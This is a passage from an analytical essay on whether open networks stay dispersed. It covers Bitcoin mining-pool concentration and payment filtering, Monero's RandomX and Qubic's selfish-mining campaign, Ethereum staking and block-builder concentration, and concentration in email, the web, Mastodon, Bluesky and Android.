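At the time, the software limited blocks to one megabyte, which allowed only a few payments per second. One camp wanted bigger blocks, while the other preferred SegWit, a change that made room for more payments without forcing everyone to update their software. SegWit needed support from 95% of blocks over about two weeks, and for months its support stayed far below that. In May more than 50 companies, including pools with over 80% of the hashrate, signed the New York Agreement, a compromise to activate SegWit and then double the block size limit.

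Many users and developers rejected the second half of the deal. Some also lost patience with the miners over SegWit and ran software that, from 1 August, would refuse any block that didn't signal support for it. Miners who ignored them risked earning coins that part of the market wouldn't accept. The pools signalled support before the deadline, and SegWit took effect in August. Some supporters of bigger blocks forked the network on 1 August to create a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. In November the organisers of the deal called off the doubling for lack of agreement, although most of the hashrate still signalled for it.

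The pools lost because nodes check every block against their own copy of the rules. Miners who made oversized blocks would have produced a different coin, and futures prices suggested that traders would pay far less for it than for the original.

This is strong evidence that a majority of the hashrate can't change the rules by itself. It is less clear who stopped the majority, because only a minority of nodes ran the August software and the pools gave way before anyone could test the threat. Exchanges, software developers and traders also influenced the outcome.

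The dispute also shows that measures of concentration don't capture the ability of separate pools to act together. b10c found that pooled mining was at its most dispersed in May 2017, when the two largest pools had less than 30% of the hashrate. That same month, pools with more than 80% of the hashrate signed a single agreement.

### Refusing payments

Users could resist bigger blocks because their software would have rejected them. They have much less power over pools that leave out somebody's payment, because a block without that payment breaks no rule and every node accepts it.

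The American mining company Marathon, now MARA, openly tried filtering payments. On 6 May 2021 its pool announced its first "clean" block, built to comply with the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). b10c's *miningpool-observer* compared the block with a template from b10c's own node and found five payments missing. They had appeared only 12 seconds before the block, so their absence was not good evidence of filtering. Critics pointed out that Marathon's blocks contained fewer payments and earned less in fees. The Block's *Marathon says its mining pool will stop censoring transactions* reports that the company gave up the policy within about a month.

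In November 2023, b10c's *Six OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing* concluded that the mining pool F2Pool had probably filtered payments from sanctioned addresses without announcing it. Other miners then included those payments in their blocks. F2Pool's co-founder, Chun Wang, first defended the right to refuse criminals and dictators. After an angry response, he said the pool would disable the filter "for now", according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's Anti-Censorship Ethos Surfaces After Mining Pool F2Pool Acknowledges 'Filter'* (2023).

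Filtering of sanctioned payments seems to have resumed. At the end of 2024 an exchange moved coins in more than a hundred payments that involved sanctioned addresses, which created a natural test. Fifteen of these payments were missing from the first block that could have included them. In *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks*, b10c (2025) examined the 14 blocks concerned and found innocent explanations for five, such as a payment that had only just arrived or competing payments that offered higher fees. F2Pool mined the other nine. In two of them it included a similar payment with a slightly lower fee rate than the missing one, which a pool trying to maximise its income wouldn't do. Every missing payment went through in a later block.

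Complaints got F2Pool to stop filtering for a while, but there is little sign that miners left in protest. Its share was about 14% in the year before the first filtering episode, 10% in April 2025 and 16% in October 2026. It may have stopped filtering since, but the recovery suggests that most miners don't care much whether it filters.

F2Pool's customers are miners, and the people whose payments it refuses usually aren't among them. Miners lose almost nothing when their pool skips a few payments, so they have little reason to leave, and the payers have no machines to withdraw. The threat that miners will leave protects them against high fees and late payouts, but it does much less to protect anyone else.

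For now, pools do little harm by refusing payments. If a share *f* of the hashrate refuses a payment and everyone else accepts it, the payment waits 1/(1 − *f*) blocks on average. The average wait would be 12 minutes instead of 10 if F2Pool refused, at its October share, and 24 minutes if Foundry and AntPool's whole group did. To stop the payment altogether, the miners refusing it would also have to reject other miners' blocks that contained it. A majority of the hashrate could do this indefinitely, but everyone would see it, as they saw GHash.io's share, and the miners' own coins would probably lose value.

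### Letting miners write their own templates

Two newer protocols can shift the choice of payments from the pool operator to the miners. Stratum V2 has an optional feature that lets a miner run a node, build a block template and declare it to the pool, which pays for work on it as usual. DATUM, from the pool OCEAN, also lets miners build blocks with their own nodes while keeping the rewards of pooling. If most miners did this, a government or pool owner would have to persuade thousands of miners to filter payments, rather than two or three operators.

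Seven organisations, including Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool, joined the Stratum V2 Working Group on 7 May 2026. Spark puts their combined share at about 75% of the hashrate. But joining doesn't commit a pool to using the protocol, and by mid-2026 only Braiins and a small pool called DMND had it in production. A pool can also adopt Stratum V2 for other reasons and still write all the block templates itself.

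In the October week, OCEAN found 2.9% of blocks, Braiins 1.2% and DMND none, so at most about 4% of hashrate used miners' own templates through these protocols. The true share is probably lower, because OCEAN also offers ready-made templates. Braiins helped design Stratum V2, but it also belongs to the group that b10c believes passes on AntPool's work. OCEAN's share was already 2.9% in June by D-Central's monthly count, so growth looks slow.

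The equipment is one obstacle. D-Central's *Stratum V1 vs V2 Support Matrix* lists the standard software on Bitmain's and MicroBT's machines as V1 only, although a free program can translate between the two versions. Money is probably a bigger obstacle, because transaction fees are such a small part of the reward that even a miner who chose transactions perfectly would gain almost nothing for the effort of running a node. Miners who write their own templates do it mostly on principle, or because they don't want to depend on a pool.

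Open pools are also easier to sabotage. In a post to Bitcoin's developer mailing list, *Mining pools, stratumv2 and oblivious shares*, Anthony Towns describes an attacker who joins a pool, submits the near misses that earn pay, and throws away the rare guesses that would win a block. If a pool has 3% of the hashrate and an attacker adds another 0.3%, the pool finds no more blocks than before but divides the rewards among 10% more work, so its honest members lose about 9% of their income. The attacker still collects most of what the machines would have earned honestly. Towns worries that this would drive miners towards pools that check their customers' identities and can ban cheats. Such pools could censor payments more easily, and governments could use their records to find miners.

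### What governments can reach

Governments can put more direct pressure on miners than pools can. A miner can change pools in minutes, but moving a warehouse full of machines takes months, and the machines use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. According to BeInCrypto, President Biden ordered the Chinese-backed company MineOne to stop building a mine in Wyoming and sell the property, and Venezuela announced plans to disconnect all mining farms from its grid.

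China's 2021 ban on mining was the largest test of a government's power over miners. At its peak, the country had an estimated 65% to 75% of the hashrate. The network kept running after suddenly losing about half its hashrate, which had recovered by January 2022. The difficulty rule helped. If half the machines stop, blocks take twice as long until the next adjustment, after which the remaining miners earn twice as many bitcoin for the same work. A ban in one country therefore raises the income of miners everywhere else, which encourages them to add machines.

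Many of the machines moved to North America, and the ranking of pools changed with them. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and was the largest pool a year later. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain-Tied Antpool Overtakes Foundry USA in Bitcoin Blocks Mined* (2023) attributes this to the growth of North American mining after China's crackdown. AntPool lost hashrate during the ban, but other pools lost more, so its share rose from 10% to 18%, according to CryptoSlate.

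China's ban didn't eliminate mining there. Hashrate Index estimates that in April 2026 the United States had 37.4% of the hashrate, Russia 16.9% and China 12%, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hashrate Remains Concentrated As US, Russia, And China Hold 65% Share*. Paraguay had about 5%, and no other country had more than about 3%. Nobody can track every site, and another firm, CryptoQuant, puts China's share at 15% to 20%. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30% of its 2024 revenue from Chinese buyers, up from less than 3% in 2022.

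By country, the HHI is about 1,900 and the Nakamoto coefficient is 2, up from 1 before the ban. The United States and Russia now have a majority of the hashrate between them, but they seem unlikely to cooperate on censoring payments. Mining is therefore safer from governments than it was, although an American ban could still remove more than a third of the hashrate for months.

The United States could also target pools instead of machines and order the pools to refuse a payment. Foundry, MARA Pool and Luxor found 34% of the blocks in the October week. If all three refused a payment, it would still enter a block after 15 minutes on average, so such an order would do little without help from abroad.

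A government might get that help without ordering it. Bitcoin Magazine's *Forget About The Strategic Bitcoin Reserve For A Moment* points out that it isn't clear American law requires miners to leave out payments from sanctioned addresses. The Defiant's *Non-US Bitcoin Miner Gets Caught Censoring Transactions* describes F2Pool as based in China, yet the pool left out such payments. Wang argued during the 2023 dispute that a network shouldn't depend on each participant's conscience, and that resistance to censorship has to be part of the protocol.

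## Can the rules of an open network keep it dispersed?

Bitcoin's puzzle favours people with specialised chips and cheap electricity, so they do most of the mining. A network with different rules would favour different people. Two large cryptocurrencies have tried other rules. Monero, which specialises in private payments, chose a puzzle that suits ordinary computers, and Ethereum replaced mining with deposits of money.

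### A puzzle for ordinary processors

A Bitcoin ASIC outperforms a home computer at mining because every guess takes the same sequence of operations, so the chip's maker can leave out everything else a processor does. Monero's puzzle, RandomX, changes the sequence with every guess. Monero adopted it in late 2019 to discourage specialised hardware and spread the rewards more evenly, according to Moneropedia's *RandomX*.

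According to the RandomX design document, the mining software uses the candidate block to generate a random program, a loop of 256 instructions, and runs it. The result determines the next program, and so on through a chain of eight. Only the final result counts as a guess. Some programs run much faster than others, so without the chain a miner could run only the fast ones. The chain discourages this because a miner who quits partway through loses the work already done.

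Each guess also reads 16,384 times from a dataset of about two gigabytes, which was too large to fit practically on one chip in 2019. The programs mix the kinds of arithmetic and memory access that ordinary processors (CPUs) handle well, so a chip that did it all efficiently would more or less be a CPU. Computers that only check blocks can use a slower mode that needs an eighth of the memory.

Changing the puzzle can remove ASICs for a while. When Monero changed its earlier puzzle in April 2018, its hashrate fell by more than half as ASICs stopped working. Its later puzzle, RandomX, was meant to keep them out for longer. Quarkslab's *Security Audit of Monero RandomX* found no significant shortcut in 2019. CoinDesk (2019) reported that the developer Howard Chu expected CPUs to keep their lead for at least three to five years.

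That forecast held up fairly well. Bitmain released its first RandomX machine, the Antminer X5, in September 2023, nearly four years after the switch. CriptoNoticias reports that Monero's former lead developer, Riccardo Spagni, called it a board of CPUs rather than an ASIC. The X5 used 6.37 joules per thousand guesses, roughly the same as a good desktop processor.

The Antminer X9, which Bitmain planned to ship from July 2026, needs only 2.47 joules. That gives it a real advantage over CPUs, but a far smaller one than in Bitcoin mining, where a modern ASIC is tens of thousands of times more efficient than a CPU. Home miners who already own a computer for other reasons may still be able to compete.

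Monero's developers responded with RandomX 2.0, released in March 2026. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* quotes the commentator Hugo Quinteiro, who thinks the new version reduces but doesn't eliminate the advantage of Bitmain's machines, and expects Bitmain to adapt. Every new version requires the whole network to upgrade and gives the developers more say over whose machines can earn money.

So far there is little sign that many new machines have joined the network. Monero's hashrate on 26 October was 7.17 billion guesses per second, 4.9% below its January peak, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). But X9s could have displaced home computers without raising the total hashrate.

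RandomX did not stop miners from joining pools, because a miner with one CPU needs the steady income a pool provides even more than a miner with a warehouse of machines does. In early 2022 a single pool, MineXMR, had over 40% of Monero's hashrate. Users protested, and the pool closed that August.

### What Qubic did to Monero

A puzzle that any computer can solve also lets outsiders bring in a lot of computers quickly. In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that pays people in its own token for work done on their CPUs, directed many of those CPUs to mine Monero. It sold the Monero they earned and used the money to buy back its own tokens and pay its miners bonuses. As long as the token held its value, a miner could earn more through Qubic than by mining Monero directly. In August Qubic announced that it had achieved a "51% takeover".

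The claim was hard to check because Monero's blocks don't show who mined them. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, the jobs its pool sent out and records that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network. They then compared the results with the blocks that had paid Qubic, which were revealed by keys that Qubic published after each week. Between August and mid-October 2025, they attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%, including blocks that the network later discarded.

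Qubic almost certainly never had a lasting majority. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in some hours, but it never reached 51% over a day or a week. Luck can produce such hours because Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour. A pool with 35% of the hashrate, roughly what Qubic had in its first burst of activity, would find more than half of the blocks in about 3% of hours.

Qubic could disrupt the network without a majority of the mining power. It used a tactic called selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret for a while. If Qubic finds two blocks in a row and hides them, the other miners keep working from the last public block. When one of them finds the next block, Qubic releases its two, and nodes discard the other miner's block because they follow the longer chain. These replacements, called reorganisations, became more common during the campaign and replaced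 more blocks at a time. In September one replaced 18 blocks, or about 36 minutes of payments. Nakamoto's waiting times account for reversals that deep by an attacker of about Qubic's size.

Selfish mining can earn more than honest mining, but it didn't for Qubic. When a hidden block and a public one compete at the same height, the outcome depends partly on which one other miners build on. If they never build on the attacker's block, selfish mining earns more only when the attacker has more than a third of the hashrate. Lee and Kim estimated that other miners hardly ever built on Qubic's blocks, probably because those blocks reached them late. Qubic's share of the hashrate averaged only 28.3% over the ten periods when it seemed to be hiding blocks.

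The tactic also slows the network, which makes the puzzle easier afterwards, so Qubic recovered part of its loss. Even so, it had 11,045 blocks accepted over those periods and the gaps after them, 4% fewer than it should have earned by mining honestly. Its token lost 43% of its value between 1 August and 17 October, while Monero's coin lost 1%. Qubic may still have benefited from the publicity.

Monero's users fought back without changing the network's rules. They pieced together hidden blocks from Qubic's traffic and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, then began leaving payments out of the templates it shared, so that nobody could rebuild a block in time. Developers proposed two further defences. In "detective mining", honest pools would use the information in Qubic's mining jobs to build on its hidden chain. Under "publish or perish" rules, nodes would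 give less weight to blocks that arrive late. Lee and Kim think each defence would counter particular tactics, but networks with little hashrate would remain exposed.

About 7,200 X9s would match Monero's entire October hashrate, which gives an idea of how exposed Monero is. They would use about 18 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest Bitcoin sites draw.

RandomX kept mining open to people with ordinary computers for years, as its designers intended. But it also left Monero with less of the protection that Bitcoin gets from ASICs. Someone who ruins Bitcoin also ruins the value of their mining machines, whereas a CPU owner who damages Monero can still use the CPU for something else.

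### Deposits instead of machines

Ethereum replaced mining with a system called proof of stake in September 2022. Anyone can become a validator by depositing at least 32 ether, the network's currency. Every 12 seconds the software randomly picks a validator to propose the next block, with odds proportional to the validator's deposit. Other validators then vote on the block. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit.

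Validators need hardly any electricity and no special chips, so Ethereum no longer depends on a company like Bitmain. A deposit ten times as large earns only ten times the basic reward. This removes the cost advantages that make some miners large, but it doesn't reduce the share of validators that are already large.

Concentration fell at first. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) reports an HHI of 1,009 for the ten largest validators in the month after the switch, 19% lower than the HHI for miners before it. The largest mining pool, Ethermine, had held 28.6%.

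Staking has scarce inputs of its own. Many holders have less than the 32 ether needed to run a validator or don't want to keep a computer running around the clock, and until April 2023 nobody could withdraw a deposit. Lido, the largest staking service, accepts any amount, passes it to professional operators and keeps 10% of the rewards. Customers receive stETH, a token that represents their deposit, which they can sell or borrow against. The more people trade stETH, the easier it is to sell, and this network effect makes it more useful than a smaller rival's token even if both services can run validators at the same cost.

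Lido's share of all deposits came close to a third at its peaks in 2022 and 2023. This worried many Ethereum developers, because anyone who controls more than a third of deposits can stop the network from finalising blocks, the step that makes them practically irreversible. In 2022 holders of Lido's governance token voted on whether to limit Lido's size, and more than 99% of the votes were against a limit.

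Lido's share then fell anyway, to about a quarter by the start of 2026, as exchanges, newer staking services and large investors added their own deposits. This is modest evidence that free entry can limit a dominant service, since no rule forced Lido to shrink. The figure also overstates how much one party controls, because dozens of operators run Lido's validators. But the holders of Lido's governance token still decide how it chooses those operators.

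### Why validators buy their blocks

The bigger change was in who writes the blocks. Ethereum processes payments and also runs programs, including automated exchanges, and the order of transactions in a block can be worth a lot of money.

Suppose an exchange program holds 1,000 ether and $2 million, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. It offers ether at $2,000. If the price elsewhere jumps to $2,040, a trader can buy 9.85 ether from the program for $19,901 and sell them for $20,099, a profit of $198 before fees. That purchase raises the program's price to $2,040, so the second trader in line makes no profit. Traders will therefore pay most of the $198 to whoever decides the order of trades, in return for going first. The industry calls such profits maximal extractable value, or MEV.

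Finding these profits takes fast connections and expert programmers. If every validator had to do it alone, large staking companies would earn more per ether than hobbyists and would gradually outgrow them. Most validators therefore use MEV-Boost, free software that lets them buy finished blocks:

1. Traders known as searchers look for profitable opportunities and send bundles of transactions to builders, with a payment attached.
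2. Builders combine the bundles with ordinary payments into a complete block and bid for the right to have it used.
3. A relay, a go-between that both sides trust, checks the blocks and shows the validator the highest bid without revealing the contents.
4. The validator signs that block unseen and collects the bid. The relay then publishes the block.

Validators obtained more than 92.5% of blocks this way by December 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The arrangement served its original purpose well, since a hobbyist with one validator now sees the same bids as a company with thousands. It spread MEV among validators, as Zhang and colleagues agree, but the concentration moved to the builders.

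The auction turns a small advantage into a very large market share. Suppose the transactions open to every builder are worth $100 to whoever orders them, and one builder also has a private deal worth $10. Its rivals can't bid more than $100 without losing money, so it can bid $101, win every such block and keep $9. In mining, by contrast, a small cost advantage earns a larger share of the reward but not all of it.

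Private deals are common because a searcher's idea is worth money only while it's secret, and a builder who sees it could copy it. Searchers prefer a few builders they trust, especially ones that win often, since a bundle in a losing block earns nothing. New builders therefore can't easily get the private deals they need to win blocks.

Zhang and colleagues measured this for transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. They sorted the transactions into 164,249 streams by the program each one used, and looked for exclusive streams, whose payments went to particular builders far more often than those builders' market shares would explain. Just 75 exclusive streams provided 71% of builders' revenue from trading.

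In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7%. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* reports that the top three builders produced 85.9% of all blocks between January 2024 and April 2025. It finds concentration 2.5 times as high as among miners before the switch, which implies an HHI of about 3,100. After Ethereum changed its scarce input, the power to choose transactions became much more concentrated than it had been under mining.

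It's less clear whether this had to happen. Zhang and colleagues call it inevitable when validators buy blocks from builders, because the highest bidder takes everything and success attracts more private deals. But *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) presents a model in which the market stays competitive if all builders have equally fast connections and the same access to transactions. The history seems to support the model. For most of 2023, builders competed mainly on the quality of their algorithms, which rivals could study and copy. Concentration rose sharply only from October, when exclusive deals became decisive, although the type of auction had not changed.

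Exclusive deals aren't enough to make a builder large, at least once others are established. A small builder called "I can haz block?" received 97.4% of the business from one lucrative trading program but stayed small. Zhang and colleagues also found that after October 2024, the leaders' market shares no longer rose and fell with their exclusive income. They interpret this as a sign that searchers now go to the leaders because they're the leaders. That's plausible, but the weaker correlation could have other causes.

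### The blocks without sanctioned payments

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Several companies that ran relays, including Flashbots, the developer of MEV-Boost, stopped passing on blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. Validators who took blocks from these relays also left out those transactions, often without making any decision about sanctions.

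The share of blocks passing through relays that left out sanctioned transactions reached 79% in November 2022, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. Most of those blocks probably had no sanctioned transaction to leave out. Even at the peak, a sanctioned transaction that the other 21% of blocks would accept waited fewer than five blocks on average, or about a minute. The episode was alarming mainly because it took a handful of companies only weeks to change what most of the network would process.

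By mid-2023 the share was down to about 30%. New relays opened that didn't filter anything, and validators could add one to their list without dropping the others or losing any income. Exit worked well here, and better than among Bitcoin miners, who barely reacted when F2Pool filtered payments.

But builders can leave out a transaction before a relay receives the block. Toni Wahrstätter, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, calculated in early 2024 that builders who did so were making roughly 70% of the blocks sold through MEV-Boost. An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Competition among relays had helped, but a court case removed the reason for filtering Tornado Cash, and another government order could bring filtering back.

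### Changing the rules again

Ethereum's developers now want to bring the sale of blocks into the protocol. Under one proposal, EIP-7732, a builder would make a binding bid directly to the validator and reveal the block afterwards. The builder would have to pay even if it failed to deliver the block. Neither side would need to trust a relay, so a few relay companies could no longer filter most of the network's blocks.

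This change is part of Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade, which is running late. In September, Daodu's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Slipped Again. Sepolia Now Targets October 6* (2026) reported that developers had already missed one date for a public test and still had four unresolved problems. In October, they were aiming to start on another test network, Hoodi, on the 26th, according to Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026). They have since moved that date to 15 December, and EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that the main network still has no date.

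EIP-7732 removes a middleman but does not address exclusive deals. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the auction itself produces dominant builders, EIP-7732 would make their dominance permanent. If the cause is instead unequal access to transactions, the remedy is to share those transactions among builders.

Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind launched BuilderNet to keep block building dispersed. Its members pool the transactions they receive inside secure hardware that is meant to stop any of them from copying searchers' ideas. It made 25.5% of blocks by January 2026. Zhang and colleagues argue that it mostly replaced Beaverbuild, because its transactions come from nearly the same sources. They add that its members no longer bid against each other and that the hardware requirement makes entry harder. *Boost+* (2026) proposes a different design that would end exclusive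 deals while still rewarding builders for better algorithms.

Forced inclusion lists are a more modest measure. They don't stop a few builders from winning most auctions, but they limit which transactions those builders can refuse. In FOCIL, the leading version, the software picks 16 validators at random for each block. Each validator lists some of the public transactions still waiting, and the builder has to include them if there's room. If it doesn't, other validators won't vote for the block.

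One willing validator out of 16 is enough to get a transaction onto a list. If 79% of validators refused to list it, the chance that all 16 would refuse is 0.79¹⁶, or about 2%. Stratum V2 would also return the choice of payments to many people, but only if pools and miners choose to use it, whereas validators would enforce FOCIL on every builder. Developers left FOCIL out of the Glamsterdam upgrade and intend to include it in the next one.

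FOCIL wouldn't reduce builders' profits, because those come from choosing the order of transactions, which builders could still do. It also wouldn't help people who send their transactions privately so that searchers can't exploit them, because validators can't list transactions they can't see.

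## Is mining typical? Email, the web, social networks, Linux and Android

A small Bitcoin miner who doubles its machines roughly doubles its expected income, and the machines work just as well however many other people own one. In most other open systems, size brings further advantages. People join a social network because their friends are on it, and a company that has built a spam filter for a million customers can offer it to another million at little extra cost. If openness fails to disperse power mainly when size brings such advantages, these systems should be more concentrated than mining. Bluesky and Android are, but podcasts and Linux development are not. For email, the answer depends on what one counts.

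### Email

The owner of an internet domain, such as example.org, decides where its mail goes by publishing an MX record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The record names a mail server. A sender's server looks up the record and delivers the message to that server, whoever runs it. The owner can change provider by editing the record, and every address at the domain keeps working.

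Many domain owners have used this freedom to let Google or Microsoft handle their mail. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed 93,538 popular domains from 2017 to 2021. Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%, while the share of domains that ran their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%.

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports newer figures for about 659,000 popular domains. In July 2026 Google handled email for 21.8% of them and Microsoft for 16.8%, and no other named provider had more than 1.9%. Google hasn't necessarily lost ground since 2021, because the two studies used different lists of domains. Liu and colleagues also checked how each server identified itself, which reveals that Google runs a server even when the customer has given it a different name. Berezin relied on the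 names, so his estimate that 22.4% of domains still run their own server is probably too high. His figure for 2016 was 44.6%, and although his list of domains changed in between, that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Email hosting is more dispersed among less popular domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) counted 30 million domains of all kinds and found that 12% used Google for email and 9.6% used Microsoft. These shares are probably low because many small businesses use whatever mail service came with their website. They imply an HHI of about 300, compared with about 800 for Berezin's popular domains and 1,620 for Bitcoin's mining pools in October.

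But all these studies count domains, not people. Gmail.com has well over a billion users and counts as one domain. Email would certainly look more concentrated if the studies counted mailboxes, but nobody outside the large providers can do that.

Spam explains much of the move to large providers. Nottingham notes that defences against it have made running a mail server much more work, and that a small server's operator has little recourse if a large provider decides its messages are unwanted. If Google and a server with 100 users stopped accepting each other's mail, Google's users would be unable to email 100 people, while the small server's users would be unable to email anyone on Google. A good reputation with the large providers is therefore a scarce input that newcomers lack.

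Some organisations keep their own mail server but pay a specialist to filter incoming mail. Liu and colleagues found that two such firms, Proofpoint and Mimecast, were among the five companies that received mail for the most popular domains. Mail to their own university went to Proofpoint first.

Large providers can also make rules for everyone else. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail an identity check. Berezin found a visible jump in the number of domains with one. But most owners did the minimum, and only 46.9% of the 458,467 domains with a record fully enforce it.

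A sender who dislikes such a rule can't escape it by changing providers, because the recipients are the ones who chose Google. People whose payments a mining pool refuses have the same problem.

Email is still far more open than most chat services. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets users of different services talk to one another, but Nottingham points out that many of the largest operators never allowed their users to do so. Google's chat service connected to outside servers for some years, until Google replaced it with a closed one in 2013. Google could do that because its users could install a second chat app to reach their other friends. A mail service that reached only its own customers would be close to useless, so Google has to keep Gmail connected to other mail services.

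### The web

Few organizations have the resources to build a browser, even though the web's standards are published and anyone may use them. Nottingham cites browsers as an example of how complex standards can discourage new implementations. Opera gave up its own browser engine (the part that turns code into a page) in 2013, and Microsoft switched to Google's in 2020. Google publishes that engine's code through its Chromium project, and most smaller browsers use it too. Google's own browser, Chrome, accounted for about two-thirds of web use in 2025.

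Apple's browser engine, one of the few surviving rivals, depends partly on a closed system. In most countries Apple requires every iPhone browser to use this engine, so website developers can't ignore it. If Apple opened the iPhone completely, the web might end up with less variety in engines.

In 2024 and 2025, Google phased out the kind of Chrome extension that the strongest ad blockers relied on. Users could switch to Firefox, which kept supporting these extensions, or to Brave, which is built on Chromium and kept supporting a few. Many people complained, but Chrome's share didn't visibly fall. Most users either didn't notice or accepted a weaker ad blocker.

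Easy switching may do little to prevent concentration. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, though anyone can change their search engine in seconds. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google spent $26.3 billion on this in 2021, which it would have had little reason to do if defaults didn't matter. The judge also found that Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, though this may overstate the default's effect because people who use Edge may be less inclined than others to change settings.

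Content delivery networks help websites load quickly and survive attacks by keeping copies of their pages in many places and absorbing hostile traffic. They do this at a fraction of what it would cost each site alone, as Nottingham notes. About a fifth of all websites use one company, Cloudflare, and an outage there in November 2025 took down X and ChatGPT. A site can move to a competitor by changing its DNS records, but few competitors may be willing to take a controversial one. After Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022, the forum struggled for weeks to stay online.

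### Mastodon

Network effects make closed social networks hard to leave. Nottingham notes that large sites also obtained legal bans on connecting to them without permission. Facebook, for instance, won a lawsuit against a start-up that let people see several networks in one place. Two open networks try to remove this obstacle in different ways.

Mastodon is free software for running a service like Twitter. Anyone can set up a server, and people on different servers can follow one another, an arrangement called federation. Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, tracked 4,328 servers from April 2017 to July 2018 and found that the top 5% had 90.6% of the users. (The paper's summary instead gives 10% of servers almost half of the users, and the two figures can't both be right if they count users in the same way.)

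The top 5% is still about 216 servers, which is a lot of separate operators for one social network. Posts were more concentrated, since losing ten servers would have removed 62.7% of them. Many operators also rented space from the same hosting companies. If five hosting networks had failed, the largest group of users connected by follows would have shrunk from 92% of all users to 46%.

Free entry brought in many operators who didn't last. About 21% of the servers went offline for good during the 15 months, and 11% were unavailable at least half the time. Users therefore had a good reason to prefer a large server even if they had no friends there. Raman and colleagues suggested copying each post to the servers of its author's followers. The failure of the three most important hosting networks would then remove 11.4% of posts instead of about 70%. This change to the software could make small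 servers safer to use.

It is uncertain how Mastodon's users are currently distributed across servers. *Federating Governance* (2026) describes mastodon.social as the default server, with more than 10 million users, but *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) found only 6.8 million users on 11,516 Mastodon servers combined. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) found that 63.1% of 20,456 Mastodon users were on mastodon.social, but it included only people who had interacted with users of Threads, Meta's competitor to X. People on large servers were more likely to have done this, so mastodon.social's share of all Mastodon users is probably lower.

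A Mastodon user who moves to another server can take their followers but not their old posts. Moving the followers requires the old server's cooperation, so it is impossible if that server has disappeared.

### Bluesky

Bluesky's designers separated the jobs that one Mastodon server does. A personal data server holds a user's posts and connections, a relay collects new posts from all these servers, and an app shows them. Users can change their data server and keep their name, posts and followers. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) points out that if the company behind Bluesky became hostile, users could move their data and carry on in a copy of the app.

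Hardly anyone has moved off the company's servers. The *AT Protocol PLC directory counter* (2026) found about 61 million accounts on those servers in April 2026 and 23 million elsewhere, which would give the company a 73% share and an HHI of about 6,000. But about 22 million of the outside accounts were bots on a single host. Without them, the company's share is about 98% and the HHI is about 9,700, close to a complete monopoly.

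The cost of equipment doesn't explain this. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) says relays need substantial computing resources, but they have become much cheaper. *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) explains that relays no longer have to store a copy of everyone's data, because the protocol changed in 2025. The developer fig is building a full public copy anyway, without images and video, on a $20,000 grant that covers development and a year of operation. A competitor to Chrome's engine would cost thousands of times as much. But the grant came from Bluesky, so even this independent project relies on the company's money.

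Blacksky, an outside group, runs its own data server, relay, moderation and app, according to plurality.leaflet.pub (2026). In January, however, Bluesky was still the only operator of the service that assembles the whole network for its app. The company also ran the directory that apps use to find each account. It planned to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association, according to its *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025).

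Perhaps most users stay because moving gains them nothing at present. The app works the same whichever server holds the account, as fig notes. Waag Futurelab, a Dutch institute, moved to a European non-profit host for a political reason, which was to depend less on big platforms (*Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky*). Few ordinary users seem to feel as strongly about this.

The software developer Dan Abramov argues that counting servers, as Mastodon's users do, is the wrong way to measure a network like Bluesky's, since people can swap hosts and apps separately. His objection is fair and fits Baumol's theory. In the one small test so far, Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 because of a state law on age checks, but the block applied only to its own app, and people there could still reach the network through other apps.

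Leaving during an emergency is harder. If a host disappears or refuses to let a user go, the user needs a backup and a recovery key set up in advance, which people who trust their host are the least likely to have.

Neither network has solved the problem of attracting an audience. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) quotes an estimate that Bluesky's mobile app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, down 27% in a year. Threads reported more than 400 million in August 2025. Bluesky's open protocol lets users leave the company that runs it without losing their friends there, but it can't bring over friends from closed networks, where most people's friends are.

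### Android

Google gives away the code of its phone operating system, Android, and anyone may change it and sell phones that run the changed version. But most customers outside China want the Play Store, Google Maps and other programs that Google doesn't give away. Google used its control over these programs to limit what phone makers did with the free code.

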